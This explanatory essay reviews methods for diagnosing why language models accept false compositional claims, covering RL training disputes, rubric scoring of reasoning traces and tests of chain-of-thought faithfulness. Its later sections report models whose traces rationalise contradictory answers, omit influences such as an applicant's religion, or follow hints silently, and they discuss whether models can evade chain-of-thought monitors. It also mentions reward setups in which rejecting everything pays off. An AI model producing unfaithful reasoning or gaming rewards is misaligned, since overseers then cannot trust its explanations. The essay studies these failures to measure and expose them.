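The "Alright" result suggests a way to test claim verification without any helper. After the model's first check of each claim, true or false, researchers could insert the words "The claim also says" and let it continue. If the model then mentions ethnic background, rejects the false claim and still accepts the true one, it could do the inference all along and had been stopping too early. If it addresses the phrase about background but misjudges it, that points to a reasoning bottleneck.

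### Training on the failures themselves

Researchers can also train a model instead of nudging it on each claim. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on compositional examples, using both supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning. They report that it learned to reject more claims but didn't get better at reasoning about how the evidence fits together.

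This result seems to support a bottleneck, but they report it in one sentence, without accuracy figures, the number of examples or the mix of true and false claims. The mix could matter a great deal, because if 70% of the training claims were false and the model earned a reward for each correct verdict, rejecting everything would earn 70% of the possible reward. The model might then learn to be strict before it learned to combine evidence. A fairer attempt would use equal numbers of matched true and false claims and reward a rejection only if the model identified the error.

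Liu and colleagues also doubt that more training is a simple solution. They cite Yue and colleagues, who started a dispute about what reinforcement learning can add. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of solution that earned a reward. They compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

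An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones, while distillation can add them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and similarly concludes that training changed the probabilities of the final output but left the internal representations of arithmetic errors much as they were.

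### Evidence that training does more

Later studies found both gains and losses in the problems a model could solve after training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve problems it had solved before. Comparing total pass@256 doesn't show these separate changes, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained model could not.

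A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds in 0.2% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, so some problems would seem to become solvable even without training. The paper on overtraining analyzes this noise. It also reports an experiment in which a model trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts still rose above the base model's pass@256 on hard benchmarks.

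To test the idea that training only makes likely answers likelier, Zhang and colleagues used a sampling method that has this effect on the base model without training. The method improved results on easier maths, but on the 2024 AIME the base model scored 9.6% with it and 10.0% without it, while the trained model scored 23.1%. So making likely answers likelier does not seem to account for the gain from training. The method also raised the share of AIME replies without a final answer from 12% to 22%, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

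Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about 0.1% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this kind of change as a new ability, because the model can now complete chains of steps that were previously out of reach. Someone on the other side could say that the model could already do each step some of the time.

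The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, offers a partial reconciliation. In artificial tasks, reinforcement learning led to new combinations of skills when earlier training had taught the basic skills separately, but not when earlier training had used complete solutions. The starting point also matters because a model that never produces a right answer gets no reward to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position in which training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. It would also fit the mixed results of longer training, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes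 as lasting gains on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others.

### What success after training would mean

The dispute makes it hard to use retraining to test what a model could do before. Suppose retraining had taught Qwen3-8B to reject the false claim about the Japanese trial and accept the true one. The model might have been able to combine the criteria all along and acquired only the habit of trying, or it might have learned to combine them from the training examples. Either would produce the same rise in accuracy. Similarly, a child who remembers more after long training in rehearsal may have acquired the skill as well as the habit.

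Researchers can make such a result easier to interpret by training only the habit of judging every constraint. They could give the model claims with several constraints, each settled by a single line of evidence, and reward it for judging them all. This training would give it no practice at combining evidence. If the model then did better on compositionally infeasible claims, without rejecting more true claims, it must already have had most of the necessary skill.

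The reverse experiment would train only the skill. The training examples would require the model to draw conclusions from several facts, such as who can enrol under two criteria, but would include no claims to verify. If this training helped and the habit training did not, the original failure was probably a reasoning bottleneck. If neither helped alone but the two together did, the model probably lacked both the skill and the habit.

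## Scoring how thoroughly a reasoning trace checks the claim

With prompting, steering and retraining, researchers have to infer a model's procedure from its verdicts. A reasoning trace may show the procedure more directly, because it contains the checks the model wrote down before accepting or rejecting the claim. Comparing hundreds of traces requires a scoring scheme. Liu and colleagues designed one for the clinical claims in NLI4CT and had a language model apply it. The scores measure only the written checks, which may differ from the process that produced the verdict.

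### Four dimensions and two invented traces

The judge scores each trace on four dimensions, from −2 for salient-constraint checking to +2 for a full check under the closed-world rule:

| Dimension | −2 | +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing constraints | Checks one prominent constraint | Lists every constraint before checking any |
| Covering non-salient constraints | Stops at the salient constraint | Also checks less prominent constraints and those that combine evidence |
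| Respecting the limits of the evidence | Accepts because the claim fits part of the evidence | Rejects when the claim goes further than the evidence |
| Drawing a warranted verdict | Notes gaps but accepts anyway | Reaches a verdict that follows from all the gaps |

Liu and colleagues convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. They don't give the formula, but the simplest conversion of a total $T$ between −8 and +8 is

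$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{T+8}{16}$$

Each dimension then accounts for up to 25 points.

To see how the rubric works, consider two invented traces that both accept the false claim about the Japanese trial. One stops early:

> The criteria require primary invasive breast cancer, HER2 overexpression or amplification, and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The claim describes the same patients, so the evidence supports it.

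The other considers every constraint but combines the facts wrongly:

> The claim is that the trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer, that women with tumours over 2 cm can enrol, and that background makes no difference. The criteria confirm the disease and the tumour size. Only Japanese women are eligible, but among them the criteria do not distinguish by region or ethnicity, so background makes no difference. The evidence supports the whole claim.

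In the longer trace, the model applies the nationality rule too soon. It checks whether background matters among the women who remain, but the claim is about all women with such tumours.

| Dimension | Stops early | Combines wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Listing constraints | −1 | +2 |
| Covering non-salient constraints | −2 | +2 |
| Respecting the limits of the evidence | −2 | −2 |
| Drawing a warranted verdict | 0 | 0 |
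| Score out of 100 | 18.75 | 62.5 |

The verdict dimension is awkward to score here because both verdicts are wrong, yet each follows from the reasoning in its trace. Neither trace contains an acknowledged gap that is then disregarded. Zero is a compromise, and a stricter rater might give both traces −2.

The total also obscures the most useful difference, which is in the listing and coverage dimensions. On those two alone, rescaled to 0–100, the trace that stops early would score 12.5 and the one that combines wrongly would score 100.

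### Results on the clinical claims

Liu and colleagues report average scores separately for false claims that a model correctly rejected and false claims that it wrongly accepted:

| Model and prompt | Standard claims: rejected | Standard claims: accepted | Compositional claims: rejected | Compositional claims: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2 | 61.7 | 92.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83.0 | 61.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
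| Gemini, open-world prompt | 87.7 | 59.2 | 92.0 | 63.6 |
| Gemini, closed-world prompt | 88.0 | 63.2 | 93.9 | 63.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.1 | 71.4 | 92.1 | 70.9 |

(In the paper, both of the rows for Gemini's changed prompts have the label "+OWA". The row with 93.9 must be the closed-world one, because Liu and colleagues quote that figure for the closed-world prompt in their text.)

In every row, traces that led to wrong acceptances scored far lower than traces that led to correct rejections. For Gemini on compositionally infeasible claims, the averages were 65.1 and 91.4. The closed-world prompt raised the average for correct rejections to 93.9, but the average for wrong acceptances stayed low, at 63.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that failed traces end early, at the salient constraint, and present the scores as further evidence of a reasoning bottleneck.

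If failed traces do end early, a strategy choice explains them at least as well as a bottleneck does, because a trace that stops at the tumour criteria contains no attempt at the inference. A bottleneck could still produce such a trace if the model left out the nationality line because it could not work out how the line affected the claim. Failed traces that score high on listing and coverage but then misjudge the faulty constraint would be better evidence of a bottleneck.

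It isn't clear that the failed traces end early, though. Under the simple conversion, 65.1 is above the midpoint of the scale and slightly above the score of the invented trace that checks everything. A trace that stops early should typically score much lower. The judge may give high scores in general, since Liu and colleagues say most traces score between 75 and 90. An average of 65 could also come from a mixture of very different traces, so the distribution of scores on each dimension would be more informative than the average.

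### How the verdict affects the score

The verdict dimension rates whether the model's acceptance or rejection was justified, so the scores depend on the outcomes they are supposed to explain. The dimension on the limits of the evidence has the same problem, because a trace gets +2 for rejecting an overreaching claim and −2 for accepting one on partial grounds. A change from +2 to −2 on one dimension lowers the score by 25 points, and Gemini's gap between correct rejections and wrong acceptances is 26.3 points. Scoring the verdict could therefore account for most of the gap even if the model checked the claims equally thoroughly in both cases. Liu and colleagues could test this by recalculating their existing scores without these two dimensions.

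The rubric would also penalise a model for sensibly stopping early. For example, a model can properly reject a claim with the wrong tumour size after reading only the size criterion. This penalty may partly explain why correct rejections of standard claims score lower than correct rejections of compositional claims. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to compositional claims prompting more thorough checking.

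A fairer test would compare wrong acceptances with correct acceptances of true compositional claims, because the verdict is the same in both groups and properly accepting a claim always requires a full check. If correct acceptances also scored about 65, that score would only reflect how the model writes when it accepts a claim. If they scored 90, the model probably checked less thoroughly when it wrongly accepted claims.

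The verdict also affects the comparison between models. Correct rejections score higher, so a model that makes more of them automatically gets a higher average. Liu and colleagues point out that average trace scores on compositional claims rank the models in the same order as accuracy does (84.9 for Gemini, 88.0 for GPT-5-mini and 89.2 for Sonnet), and they treat this as independent confirmation. But if Sonnet's traces had scored the same as Gemini's for each kind of verdict, Sonnet would still have averaged about 87.8, so its higher accuracy explains about two thirds of its lead over Gemini.

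The nearly unchanged score under the closed-world prompt is more informative. The averages imply that this prompt reduced Gemini's wrong acceptances from about 50 to about 45 of the 203 compositional claims. If the five newly rejected claims had been among the more thoroughly checked failures, with traces that scored 80, removing them would have lowered the average of the rest from 65.1 to 63.4, the same drop that Liu and colleagues found. The prompt therefore probably did little to make the remaining failed traces more thorough. If the scores measure checking at all, Gemini did not follow the instruction to check every part of the claims it still wrongly accepted, so the prompt's failure on those claims is poor evidence of a bottleneck.

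### Agreement with a human rater

One person with research experience in language processing scored 50 of the traces without seeing the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between this person and the judge by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the traces in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 for correct traces and 0.53 for incorrect ones.

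The agreement is only moderate, and the figure for incorrect traces is very uncertain. The sample kept the natural proportion of correct and incorrect traces, so it probably included only about ten incorrect ones. With so few, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with no agreement.

Liu and colleagues add that the correlation is lower when correct and incorrect traces are combined, and they attribute this to the narrow range of scores. This explanation is hard to accept because the judge scored incorrect traces more than 20 points below correct ones, so combining the two groups should widen the range. If the human rater had seen a similar difference, the combined correlation would normally be higher than the separate ones. The lower value suggests that the rater saw a smaller difference, which would undermine the main result.

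### Labelling the main strategy

Researchers can also label the main strategy in each trace, instead of scoring its thoroughness, and calculate accuracy for each strategy. Nguyen and Salim (2026) did this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, for a task in which a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. The right answer is always yes, even when the belief is false. They used a language model to label 9,000 traces from ten open-weight models with one of five strategies, which included checking the facts and repeating the user's statement.

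When the belief was false, traces that checked the facts reached the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. The judge's labels agreed fairly well with 200 hand-assigned labels, with a kappa of 0.78 overall and 0.60 to 1.00 for individual strategies.

Part of the gap in accuracy follows from how the labels are defined. Nguyen and Salim define fact-checking as testing whether the claim is true and using the result to decide whether the user's stated belief is correct. A model that does this with a false belief will usually answer no, which the task counts as wrong. Nguyen and Salim also warn that some prompts may both encourage fact-checking and make the question harder.

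Nguyen and Salim therefore tested the strategy by instructing models either to fact-check or not to. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, while requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. This is good evidence that the models could do the task but were using the wrong procedure. The evidence would be stronger if the right answer to some questions were "no", because an instruction that made models say "yes" more often would also raise accuracy. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" among the options, which rules out a preference for a position but not for the word.

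In claim verification, accuracy by strategy could separate explanations that the overall accuracy cannot. Here are two invented breakdowns that would both produce about Gemini's 26.1% acceptance rate on the compositionally infeasible claims in NLI4CT:

| Possible cause | Traces that stop early | False claims accepted after an early stop | False claims accepted after a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
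| Mostly a strategy choice | 30% | 80% | 3% |
| Mostly a bottleneck | 5% | 80% | 23% |

Researchers would need traces with both right and wrong verdicts to fill in such a table. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only traces whose verdict matched the label, so the six reasoning patterns they identified can't provide the data for it. They also acknowledge that sorting traces into patterns by hand involves subjective judgement.

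### Finding the first false step

A third method is to find the point where a trace first goes wrong. Hegde (2026) tried this in *Detection Is Not Enough*, using school maths problems and LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved 27.8% of the test problems. A computer algebra program checked every equation in each trace. It found a false equation in only 32.9% of the failures, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step.

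In most of the other failures, the model did the arithmetic correctly but solved the wrong problem. In one question, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and got $82. Every equation is true, but the right answer is $18. Wrong plans like this made up 23.8% of failures, and misread questions another 23.7%. Hegde's detector, which relies on signs of internal inconsistency, flagged only 12% of wrong-plan failures on the test problems but 18.3% of correct traces.

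The trace that stops at the tumour criteria also contains only true statements before the verdict. Its error is an omission, so the first false step is the verdict. In the trace that combines the facts wrongly, the first false step is the statement that background makes no difference. Researchers can use this contrast if they record "no false step before the verdict" as a result. If they discard such traces because they can't locate the error, they will exclude traces that stopped early and make a bottleneck look more common than it is.

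A person can catch false statements that an equation checker cannot, but people often disagree about where an argument first fails. In a pilot study reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators read solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The biggest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning that the model later abandoned.

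The first false step may also be unrelated to the verdict. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracks which steps in a trace depend on which others, and reports that 79.6% of errors did not connect to the final answer. If a model misstates the rule on earlier therapy but never uses it, that mistake does not explain why the model accepted the claim about ethnic background.

### A practical scoring protocol

When a model wrongly accepts a claim, the most useful thing to record is how it handles the faulty constraint in its trace. Researchers can identify that constraint from the corrupted node.

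| Treatment of the faulty constraint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The trace never mentions it | Shallow procedure, or missed evidence |
| The trace mentions it without judging it | Shallow procedure or too little effort |
| The trace judges it wrongly | Reasoning bottleneck |
| The trace finds the conflict but accepts the claim | Low acceptance threshold |

A simple count of correct checks would make these categories harder to tell apart. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) describes a scheme in which people score mathematics solutions by the share of standard steps covered, giving no credit for incorrect steps. This scheme would give both invented traces for the false claim about the trial two out of three, although one omits the nationality question and the other gets it wrong.

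Researchers should set the categories before they score the main sample, and use a small pilot to find definitions that people interpret differently. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) refined their labels for biased reasoning on 12 traces, had two people label 100 more, and dropped labels where the judge's agreement with people was below a kappa of 0.3. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a rating of coherence after their pilot because annotators gave the same rating 92% of the time. Researchers could test Liu and colleagues' dimensions the same way. If nearly every trace gets +1 for respecting the limits of the evidence, that dimension does little to distinguish one trace from another.

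The raters should not see the model's verdict or know whether the claim is true. Yeadon and colleagues showed that such information can strongly affect a language model acting as judge. They asked seven models to judge physics solutions with wrong final answers, and supplied a reference answer described as correct. When they replaced the true reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer, the share of solutions that the judges flagged as faulty fell by 66 percentage points. The judges passed many solutions in which they had found the exact error when given no reference answer. When sound solutions were paired with a false reference answer, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in most of the new cases the judges blamed a step in the reasoning.

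A judge that knows a claim is false and sees the model accept it may find fault with the trace for that reason. Knowing that an answer is right can instead lead a judge to miss faults. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a model solved a maths problem itself, confirmed the student's answer, and then overlooked that the student's steps were in the wrong order.

Deleting the line with the verdict may not be enough to hide it, because earlier sentences can reveal it, so a program or a person should remove those too. Mixing in traces for true claims keeps raters from assuming that every claim contains an error. If the task is to find the first false step, revealing the trace one step at a time also helps. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, gave a judge the same records of programming work with and without the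 later steps. When the judge could see what came next, it blamed a later step in 59 of 70 cases.

At least two people, and preferably three, should score the same traces independently before a language model takes over the scoring. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) provide a useful example in *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, which studies questions about images that contain text. They removed the final-answer line, withheld the correct answer from the language-model judge and used four yes-or-no criteria. Three people rated 300 traces with a kappa of 0.86, and the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with their majority ratings. The judge also had reference reasoning steps for each question, which probably made its task easier. The reasoning graphs could supply similar references for compositionally infeasible claims, as long as the judge was not told which node was corrupt.

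Gemini's roughly 50 wrong acceptances on NLI4CT would be enough for a first answer. If 35 of them never mentioned the faulty constraint, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 56% to 81%. Most of the failures would then be omissions, and the obvious next experiment would be to test a prompt that reliably makes the model address every constraint.

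## Testing whether the trace shows what the model did

Language models can process information without writing about it. If a model accepts the false claim about the Japanese trial and its trace never mentions nationality, it may have skipped that part of the claim, or it may have considered the nationality line, misjudged it, and written only about the tumour. Anyone who assumes the model skipped the line when it actually misjudged it will mistake a reasoning bottleneck for a strategy choice, and the hospital will spend its time on prompts that can't help.

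The opposite mistake is to trust a decorative trace, one that covers every constraint but does not affect the verdict. In the invented trace that combines the facts wrongly, the model writes that background makes no difference among Japanese women. The verdict to accept may have been fixed as soon as the model found the tumour criteria, before it wrote that argument. If so, a rater who trusted the trace would record a failed inference, and so a bottleneck, when the model had taken a shortcut.

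*CASE* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a causal chain in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. In a shortcut, the question affects the answer directly. Few traces would be completely faithful by this standard, because a model can still read the question while it writes the answer, so it is more practical to ask how much the answer depends on the trace.

### Plausible reasons for contradictory answers

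*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for decorative traces with ordinary factual questions. The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things, such as the release dates of two films. The second question in each pair reverses the order of the two things, so the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times.

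In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the trace shown it placed India in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

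Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguous questions alone could account for the lowest rates.

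The paper also acknowledges a more innocent explanation. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and the trace would then accurately show reasoning from a wrong fact. In the median model, 52% of the small number of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. The clearest cases of unfaithfulness are the 18% that involved a change of argument with the same facts, because differences in recall can't explain them.

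The same method would also work for claim verification. Researchers could give a model the false claim and, in a separate conversation, the claim that only Japanese women can enrol. If the model accepts both claims, treating the nationality line as irrelevant in one trace and decisive in the other, it is probably fitting its stated reasons to its verdicts.

### Influences that traces leave out

A trace can also omit something that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one loan application, adding one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one trace and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

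Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its traces cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. A faithful trace would not cite religion in all of these cases, because some decisions would flip by chance. The reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more in one direction than the other. So religion accounts for at least a quarter of the flips, and the traces cite it about half as often as they should.

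### Traces that help without making sense

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, doubts that traces mean what they appear to mean. His group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Each training example included a trace of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models later wrote.

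Some models were trained on correct traces and others on swapped traces, which came from different mazes but were paired with the right path for the maze being solved. On mazes like those in training, accuracy was 79.9% with correct traces, 83.3% with swapped traces and 10.0% with no traces. On one unfamiliar type of maze, models trained on another dataset scored 62.1% with correct traces and 95.4% with swapped ones. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, reports that in question answering, too, fine-tuning on incorrect traces worked better than fine-tuning on correct ones.

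*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from a later experiment. The experiment used artificial school maths problems in which a program can check each step. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

| Traces in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
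| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces did not help models solve familiar problems. Models with swapped traces solved 82% of them, the result Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but models with no traces solved 88%. Most of those problems were apparently easy enough to solve without a useful trace. On the longest problems, only correct traces raised accuracy much above the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

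It isn't clear why irrelevant traces helped so much with mazes but not with maths. Both experiments show that a model can write a meaningless trace and still answer correctly, but these models learned to write them from their training data. A commercial model that learned from ordinary human text may behave differently. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* covers the wider dispute. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling words to jog one's memory, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model is "reasoning like a human would".

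### When the model has to write the steps down

The best argument for trusting traces starts with a language model's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before writing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that these extra tokens increase what such a model can compute.

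*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to monitoring. It suggests that earlier studies found misleading traces because the models could answer without them. If a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning, its trace can't be a justification for an answer it already had.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model relies more on its trace when questions are harder. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. On school maths, it usually continued as if the error weren't there.

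Some of this increase may not be due to the inserted errors. Gemma originally solved only 58% of the hard puzzles, so it might sometimes have failed after an interruption even without an inserted error. Continuing from the same point in an unaltered trace would show how often this happens. But Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words, so the errors probably caused many of the failures.

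Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used two methods to measure how much Qwen3-4B relies on its trace. The model followed chains of two to six invented facts and wrote down each intermediate name. When the researchers replaced one name in the text, the final answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that name, the figure was 76.9%.

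They conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its written steps. The activation method has limits too, since replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Both methods show that the trace mattered a lot in this task, which resembles looking up and combining evidence.

A necessary trace can still leave out important influences, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave Qwen3-8B difficult thyroid diagnoses and kept cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. They then removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

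$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the model's chances of a correct answer with and without the fact. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, yet the traces almost never used it as a reason.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) offer an account of how this can happen. They collected traces in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the same model increasingly long portions of each trace, with the hint removed. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had evidently biased many small choices along the way.

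So a trace can contribute to the model's answer without showing what biased the reasoning. In the trial example, the close match on tumour size might lead the model to read the nationality line too generously. The model would really have made the bad inference in its trace, but that would not show that it is unable to do better. Researchers could start a new conversation and ask only whether women of any background can enrol. A right answer would be evidence against a bottleneck.

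Claims also differ in how much written reasoning they require. A capable model can probably apply the nationality line without writing about it. Comparing two systems at nine noise levels in the chart example takes many more steps, so a short trace there is better evidence that the model skipped the comparison. A basic check is to ask for verdicts with no trace. If accuracy on compositionally infeasible claims stays the same, the model doesn't need its traces, and they may well play no part in its verdicts.

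### Ways to alter a trace

Researchers can find out whether a trace matters by changing it and seeing what happens to the verdict.

| Test | What researchers do | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after each sentence and demand a verdict | The model had not yet settled on its verdict |
| Insert an error | State that women of any nationality can enrol, then let the model continue | The model relies on what the trace states |
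| Paraphrase | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | The exact wording matters as well as the content |
| Resample | Go back to just before a sentence and let the model continue many times | The sentence affects where the reasoning goes |
| Remove evidence | Blank out the line that a step cites | The model needs that line |

Cutting the trace short is the easiest test, but the result is easy to misread. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early study that used this test, warns that a model can write its reasoning after reaching a conclusion and still faithfully describe how it got there. For example, the model could recognise at once that the nationality line refutes the claim, then explain exactly that.

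Forcing an early verdict can also hide the importance of a plan. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "Now I will check the rest of the claim" and gets to nationality only later. The forced verdict would be acceptance both before and after that sentence, so the sentence would seem useless. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. In the paper's maths problems, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps had more effect than calculations.

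Handwritten edits also weaken these tests. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had little effect on decisions, while sentences the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects. A model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit what it was writing. Researchers also need to control for length, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests using an irrelevant trace as long as the original.

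*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) removes evidence by replacing the cited passage with a marker that something is missing. For the nationality line, as before, substituting a line that admits women of any nationality is a better test than marking the line as missing.

All the tests on the trace itself require its full text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that some providers return only a summary of a hidden trace, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw traces private, so researchers will usually have to run these tests on open-weight models such as Qwen3.

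### Deleting the sentence about nationality

Suppose a model correctly rejects the false claim and writes this trace:

> The criteria confirm the disease and the tumour size. Only Japanese women are eligible. The claim includes women of every background, so the evidence contradicts it.

Researchers should delete everything from the middle sentence onwards, because the last sentence gives the conclusion and a test that kept it would prove little. They should then let the model continue 100 times, redrawing the next sentence if it repeats the deleted one. For comparison, they should also let it continue 100 times with the middle sentence in place.

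Say the model rejects the claim 96 times with the sentence and 85 times without it. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 19, so the sentence seems to matter only a little. But the researchers should also check what the model wrote afterwards:

| Continuations after the deletion | Number | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Mention nationality later | 85 | 82 |
| Never mention nationality | 15 | 3 |

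The model nearly always rejects the claim when it returns to nationality and seldom rejects it otherwise. The deletion had a small effect because the model usually worked out the same point again. Macar and colleagues call an idea's tendency to return after deletion its resilience, and measure it by how many times they have to resample before the idea stays out of the trace. They then estimate the idea's effect from traces in which it never returns.

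The 15 continuations without nationality are too few for a precise estimate. They may also be unusual, because the model may have left nationality out when it was already leaning towards acceptance. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking all 100 continuations and redrawing each sentence that mentions nationality until it no longer does. If the verdict still doesn't change, there are several possible reasons.

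| Why the verdict stays the same | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model worked out the point again in different words | Read the continuations and resample those sentences too |
| The model uses the nationality line without writing about it | Change the line in the trial report and see whether the verdict changes |
| Nationality never affected the verdict | Make the same change; the verdict should stay the same |
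| The model ignored an unnatural edit | Use replacement sentences that the model itself produced |

Changing the line in the report also shows how common silent checks are. Suppose the model, writing a fresh trace each time, rejects the false claim in 80% of attempts with the original line and in 20% when the line is changed to admit women of any nationality. By the formula from Bürger and colleagues, the original line influenced at least $(0.80-0.20)/0.80 = 75\%$ of the rejections. If only 30% of the rejecting traces give nationality as a reason, at least 45% of the rejections relied on it without saying so. For that model, a trace that doesn't mention nationality would be poor evidence that the model skipped the check.

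When the model wrongly accepts a claim, researchers need a different test. If they delete the faulty inference from the trace that combines the facts wrongly, the remaining text covers only the tumour criteria, and the model will probably accept the claim anyway. That acceptance would not show that the inference had no effect on the original answer. Researchers should instead resample the sentence until the model writes a correct version, such as that women of other nationalities cannot enrol, and then let it continue. They should do the same with a true claim.

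If the model now rejects the false claim and still accepts the true one, its verdict depends on the written inference, and the original mistake probably caused it to accept the false claim. It would then be good evidence of a bottleneck if the model never wrote the correct inference in hundreds of attempts, while frequent success would suggest that the original error was mostly bad luck.

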